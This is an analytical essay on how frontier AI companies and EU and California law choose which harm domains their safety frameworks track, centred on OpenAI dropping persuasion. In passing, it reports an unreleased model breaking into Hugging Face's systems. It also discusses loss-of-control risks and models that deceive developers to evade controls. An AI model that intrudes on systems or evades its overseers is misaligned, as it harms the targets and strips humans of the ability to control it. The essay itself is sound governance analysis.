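| Measurable | Experiments can compare AI with expert human persuaders | Donations and survey answers may not track the potential for mass harm |
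| Severe | A war or a collapse of government could pass the threshold | Most influence campaigns do far less damage |
| Net new | Holding skilled one-to-one conversations with millions of people was unaffordable in 2021 | Propaganda and advertising could already sway large populations |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | An election result is hard to reverse | Opinions can change back, and opponents can reply |

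The 2026 evidence is most relevant to whether the risk is measurable and net new. Researchers can evidently measure persuasion against strong human competitors, and an AI system that beats paid canvassers could canvass many more people at once. A donation is only a proxy for influence over an election, but OpenAI also accepts proxies in biology, where no one can ethically test whether a model would help cause an epidemic.

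Severity is harder to settle, partly because it depends on how many people a persuader can reach. As a rough guide:

average change in opinion = share of people reached × change among those reached

If open persuasion moved opinion by 21 points and reached 5% of a population, average opinion would move by about one point, enough to matter in a close vote. Covert persuasion with a one-point effect would have to reach everyone to do the same. An effect of 21 points is probably too high for an election, because the experiment was about one economic policy, and people may hold weaker views on that than on a candidate. Rival campaigns could also use the same tools.

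The two routes also involve different actors. A political group could misuse a model to run open conversations, and refusals or account bans might stop it. Covert persuasion inside a popular chatbot would more likely be done by the chatbot's operator, so safeguards against users would not help. Velez and colleagues found a small effect, which is reassuring about this second route, but an operator with hundreds of millions of users might still consider a one-point effect worthwhile.

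The definition of severe harm matters as much as the size of the effect. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If a foreign government covertly decided an election and nobody died, the harm might not qualify. Someone who thinks democratic government has a value beyond lives and money would want to change the definition before applying it.

OpenAI also seems to have applied its criteria more flexibly to AI self-improvement, which it kept on the tracked list. It described that risk as rapid acceleration with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", so the causal path to harm is also indirect. The decision may be justified because OpenAI's oversight might not keep pace if AI research sped up suddenly, whereas societies usually have some time to notice and respond to a persuasion campaign.

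OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion was defensible in April 2025, because no public evidence then tied persuasion closely to harm on the scale OpenAI required. Removing it altogether is harder to defend, because OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm", and persuasion fits that description fairly well. The 2026 results strengthen the case for a research category more than the case for full tracking, since they show a strong and measurable ability but not how it could lead to thousands of deaths.

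### Different answers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its equivalent of OpenAI's document. The entry covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

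Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. The October 2024 version had thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that carries out AI research. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough for a commitment. It also set no threshold for cyberattacks, which it planned to investigate further. Less than two years later, it released Claude Fable 5 with extensive cyber classifiers, so a subject that starts without a threshold can still receive strong protection once models become capable enough.

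Anthropic doubted how well anyone understood persuasion, and better experiments could resolve that doubt. OpenAI's main objection, however, concerned the kind and scale of harm, and experiments on donations or opinions can't settle how much harm a company should require before it lists a subject.

OpenAI now has a second, different list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This list covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

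The second list also uses a much lower bar for severity. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to at least a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company's findings on a subject may depend largely on which bar it chose before the assessment.

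### What measurability leaves out

The measurability criterion has a circular effect. OpenAI tests models regularly for the capabilities it tracks, and it tracks only those it can test for. A danger that nobody has studied therefore tends to stay unstudied, and its absence from test results may look like evidence that it is small.

OpenAI addresses this problem with research categories. These include nuclear weapons, which it cannot fully assess by itself, and it has committed to developing threat models and tests for every category in the group. Some of these categories, such as the ability to act alone over long periods, also affect releases. If a model might have this ability and reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself.

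Putting a subject in a research category, though, mostly commits OpenAI to further work, with no deadline. The subject could stay there for years while models improved. OpenAI also promises to share summaries of its findings only "where feasible", so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the work is progressing.

A company could drop the requirement and list every serious danger, measurable or not. The harmful manipulation entry in OpenAI's legal framework suggests what would result. The framework describes three tiers of capability, with examples of each, for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, but it has no tiers for manipulation and calls the company's approach to it "exploratory". Without tiers, no test result for manipulation could trigger stronger safeguards.

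OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better safeguard against manipulation than testing before release. This is reasonable for influence operations, because a political message that may be harmless on its own becomes harmful when thousands of coordinated accounts post versions of it, and only someone watching the accounts can detect the coordination. But monitoring finds misuse only after it has begun, and it gives the company no reason to hold back a model whose persuasive ability has risen sharply.

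To meet the "measurable" criterion, a test must also closely track the potential for severe harm, and few tests in any domain clearly do. Multiple-choice questions about virology, for example, measure knowledge that an attacker would need, but not whether the attacker would succeed. OpenAI might have to drop biology if it applied the criterion strictly. It seems to apply the criterion loosely there, and if it did the same for persuasion, the 2026 experiments would probably be good enough.

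Like measurability, the fifth criterion can hide a danger, because it works against harms that build up slowly. For example, fraud that used AI to steal small sums from a great many people could eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The total would reach OpenAI's threshold, since the Preparedness Framework doesn't require a single incident. But the losses would accumulate over years, and banks and police could recover some of the money, so the harm might count as neither instantaneous nor irremediable. The deaths described in the lawsuits against OpenAI are irremediable, but a court would first have to establish that ChatGPT contributed to them, and they number far fewer than the thousands the threshold requires.

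A company has more time to respond to slow harms than to a pandemic, but leaving them off its list is safe only if someone tracks them by other means and has the authority to change the product when they grow.

### How OpenAI looks for new domains

In 2023 OpenAI promised to search continuously for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks not yet on its list. A dedicated team would follow new research and watch for unexpected kinds of misuse, then argue for any new category in its monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and the board. Each proposed change had to include the evidence for and against it. The team could ask for an urgent decision if a risk developed suddenly.

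The 2025 framework describes the search more generally, as a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on OpenAI's own research and on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. OpenAI reviews the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year. The framework keeps the urgent procedure but no longer includes the separate search for unknown risks or the monthly report.

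The legal framework has more specific triggers. OpenAI must reassess it at least every 12 months, considering changes in the law, new model capabilities, better safeguards and incidents anywhere in the industry. If OpenAI makes a material change, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Other companies have made similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists periodic updates among the features these policies share. But a company could keep a promise to update its policy by adjusting thresholds for existing harm domains, without looking for new ones.

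So far, OpenAI's 2026 revision seems to follow that pattern. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons for the wider changes to the company's safety practices, both concerning cybersecurity, which OpenAI already tracked. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

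In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The approach extends to earlier stages of a model's development, with closer monitoring, stronger evidence that the model behaves as intended and better-isolated research computers. The announcement leaves the list of harm domains unchanged. As of 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

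The system card for GPT-6.2, released in November, assesses the same three tracked categories as the April 2025 list. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two. A day after the card came out, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage: research, use inside the company and release to the public. This could help with unlisted harms, because isolating a model during research limits what it can do in any domain, but it doesn't set a capability threshold for persuasion, fraud or self-harm.

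In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. When it gave Astra that rating on 1 September 2026, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. By then the company had tightened many of its practices, but in response to a break-in and a test result rather than through a scheduled review.

Test results can give that kind of warning only in domains the company already tests. OpenAI could see Astra approaching a cybersecurity threshold because it had set thresholds for cybersecurity. It has none for persuasion, so the first sign of a dangerously persuasive model might come from outside researchers, as it did with the donation experiment, or from an influence operation already under way.

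## Lists in law: the EU Code of Practice and California's frontier AI act

OpenAI could remove persuasion from its domain list in April 2025 without anyone's permission. Since then, legal rules in the European Union and California have given developers lists that they can't shorten. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The EU Code combines a short list of risks with a duty to look for others, while California's list is part of the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

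### The EU's four named risks and the search for others

The AI Act defines systemic risk very broadly. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, made this more concrete by naming four risks that every company signing the Code's safety chapter must assess:

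- **CBRN**: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control**: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation**: distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Before it releases a model, a signatory must also search for other systemic risks:

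1. It lists risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and risks to public mental health, privacy, economic security and democratic processes. The company must take account of serious incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and of relevant information from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.
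2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Every systemic risk must have the three features in the AI Act's definition. The company also considers whether the harm would be fast, hard to reverse or within the power of a few people to cause. Possible sources include the model's capabilities, its tendencies and its circumstances, such as the number of users and how easily attackers can remove its safeguards.
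3. It decides which of these risks are systemic and adds them to the four named ones.
4. For every risk on the combined list, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.
5. It sets measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk that the company found in its own search, it may use other criteria. The four named risks must have tiers.

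The second step could remove many of the harms that the first includes. Fraud and encouragement of self-harm fit the first step's categories, but a company could argue that they are not specific to the most advanced capabilities because older models cause them too. The company would have to describe its search for risks in a report to the AI Office, which could then challenge the reasoning.

The Code lets companies combine domain-scoped safeguards with general robustness. It requires protections robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and it encourages targeted methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine.

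### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a minimum size for the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

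- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion just because a rival's foundation model gives the same dangerous answer. The act also doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

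Many other harms fall outside the act's definition because they don't match any of the three kinds of conduct. The most surprising omission is a cyberattack that a person closely directs, because Anthropic and OpenAI built their cyber classifiers largely to prevent such misuse. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would also fall outside the definition, both because the attacker killed or injured fewer than 50 people and because helping a person plan a shooting is not on the list.

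The table applies both texts to some of the harms discussed so far. A court or regulator might read the wording differently.

| Case | California's definition | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help to someone who releases a wheat disease, destroying $2 billion of crops | Probably inside, if a crop disease counts as a biological weapon | Probably inside, as a CBRN risk |
| A criminal closely directs a model through a $2 billion cyberattack | Probably outside, because a person supervises it | Inside, as cyber offence |
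| A model carries out the same attack with no human oversight | Inside | Inside, as cyber offence or loss of control |
| A foreign government uses a model to manipulate voters in a national election | Outside | Inside, as harmful manipulation |
| Criminals use a model to steal small sums from millions of people | Outside, because people direct it and there is no single large incident | Not named, but economic security is an example for the search |
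| A chatbot worsens many users' suicidal thoughts over several years | Outside | Not named, but public mental health is an example for the search |

For risks that meet the definition, the act mostly requires disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains their capability thresholds and protections, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They choose the capability thresholds themselves, and the act doesn't require them to look for dangers beyond its definition. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach".

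### Fixed list, open definition, or list plus search

California's fixed list is the most predictable of these designs, because a company can check a threat against specified conduct and numbers. But nobody can say in advance whether an attack would injure 40 people or 60, so the developer still has to judge which risks are large enough to be covered.

Taken alone, the AI Act's definition is open. It could cover almost any serious harm, including one nobody has thought of yet, so lawmakers wouldn't need to amend it when a new threat appeared. But a company can't easily tell what it must test for, and it has a commercial reason to read the definition narrowly. Companies that don't sign the Code must still meet the act's obligations and find another way to show that they do.

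The Code combines four named risks with a search for others, which gives companies certainty about the four and leaves room for more. It should cover more than California's list, but how much more depends on how seriously each company searches, since a careless search could produce the same four risks every time.

The designs also differ in how easily new harms can be added. A signatory to the Code can add a risk the next time it assesses a model, without waiting for a revision of the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also included recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code.

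In California, only the legislature can add a kind of conduct to the statutory list. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the state must regularly review which companies and models the act covers, but not which harms.

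### Legal force in late 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

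The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. It will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission's overview mentions no amendments or enforcement actions.

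California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to fall under the law's main requirements. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

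The act's first prominent test came when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury, one involves harm from a catastrophic risk, and the last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and does limited damage will often match none of these. Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, told Pho that the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill.

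OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the proposed Assure Act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Those extensions would not by themselves add a harm domain.

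New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". The US government relied on export controls, not on any of these laws, when it moved against Claude Fable 5 in June.

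### How OpenAI answers both regimes

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is both the company's California framework and the public summary of its EU one. Its definitions of CBRN and cyber risk follow the Code almost word for word, while the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from California's act. Its loss-of-control category covers models that people can't shut down, as in the Code, and the crimes listed in California's act that a model might commit on its own.

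OpenAI covers harmful manipulation because the EU Code of Practice names it as a risk. California's act doesn't mention it, and OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list a year earlier. A legal list can therefore lead a company to cover a risk it had dropped, but the company may still do little about it. OpenAI publishes no risk tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires tiers for every named risk. This looks like a clear gap in its compliance unless OpenAI has given the AI Office more detail than it published.

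The framework's four categories are also the same as the Code's. OpenAI says it has "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks but doesn't publish a list of other risks it considered and rejected. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it assessed public mental health, the subject most relevant to many of the lawsuits against it.

Safety staff, lawyers, security and compliance officers, and senior executives can all propose changes to the framework, but the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed. Material changes then go to a board committee at the OpenAI Foundation and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. If the yearly assessment finds that OpenAI has not followed the EU Code, the company must draw up a plan to comply. Lawyers are better placed to notice a new legal duty than a new kind of misuse that no law mentions yet.

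OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It can therefore reconsider a risk more often, but only for models it has already assessed.

Keeping two frameworks may also limit which of OpenAI's rules California can enforce. The state penalises a company for breaking its own published framework, and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. The penalty probably does not cover the Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's stricter internal rules for its most serious risks, unless a court treats the two frameworks as one.

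### What company frameworks commit to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 12 companies' frameworks identify risks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". They took weighted averages within four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. One researcher scored each criterion, then two others checked the scores for consistency.

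The median company scored 18% overall and 16% on risk identification. OpenAI had the highest identification score, at 32%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have reached 47%.

| Part of risk identification | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Covering known risks | OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43%, the two highest scores |
| Explaining why a domain is off the list | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% |
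| Finding unknown kinds of risk | Every company scored between 0% and 10% |
| Modelling how a risk could lead to harm | Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the others between 4% and 29% |

Meta did best on risk modelling because it published concrete scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, and committed to mapping the possible causes of each catastrophe. No company published probability or severity scores for its scenarios, and none committed to using the results of attack tests to update its risk models.

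The low totals partly reflect the demanding benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational. The differences between the rows are more informative, since the same scale produced 63% for covering known risks and at most 10% for finding new ones. The study scored written commitments rather than practice, so a company might search for new dangers without promising to. It also checked whether a process existed, not how good it was. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall, but the reasons for every score are published, so readers can check for bias.

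The frameworks in the study, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, date from around the time the EU's rules began to apply, so their scores are a useful baseline for judging the Code's requirement to search for unknown risks. If the requirement works, the score for finding those risks should rise first.

### When to reopen a list

The Code contains the most detailed public rules for revising a company's framework. Signatories must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think they have become inadequate. Reasons can include a new capability, a safeguard that is losing its effect, or a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model. The Hugging Face break-in, which California's reporting rules did not cover, could therefore oblige OpenAI's rivals to re-examine their frameworks. Each assessment must also consider how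 the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months.

The search for new risks happens more often than the yearly review because it is part of the full assessment before each new model's release. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. However, signatories can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so frequent releases don't guarantee frequent new searches. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, that developers can adapt.

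For California, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and building up independent evaluation and assessment. It also calls for a response to AI systems that fully automate AI research. California's definition covers that danger only indirectly, through models that evade control or commit crimes on their own, whereas the Code lists self-improvement as a possible cause of losing control.

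These proposals give much more guidance on adding a risk than on removing one. Signatories can't drop any of the Code's four named risks. If they drop one they identified themselves, they must record how and why their framework changed. In California, a large developer must publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change to its framework. Stelling and colleagues support such records because outsiders otherwise can't tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. But neither regime sets a test that a company must pass before removing a risk it identified itself, or requires an outside expert to agree. OpenAI gave brief reasons for removing persuasion without being legally required to, so a legal duty to give reasons would have changed little unless it also specified what they had to cover.
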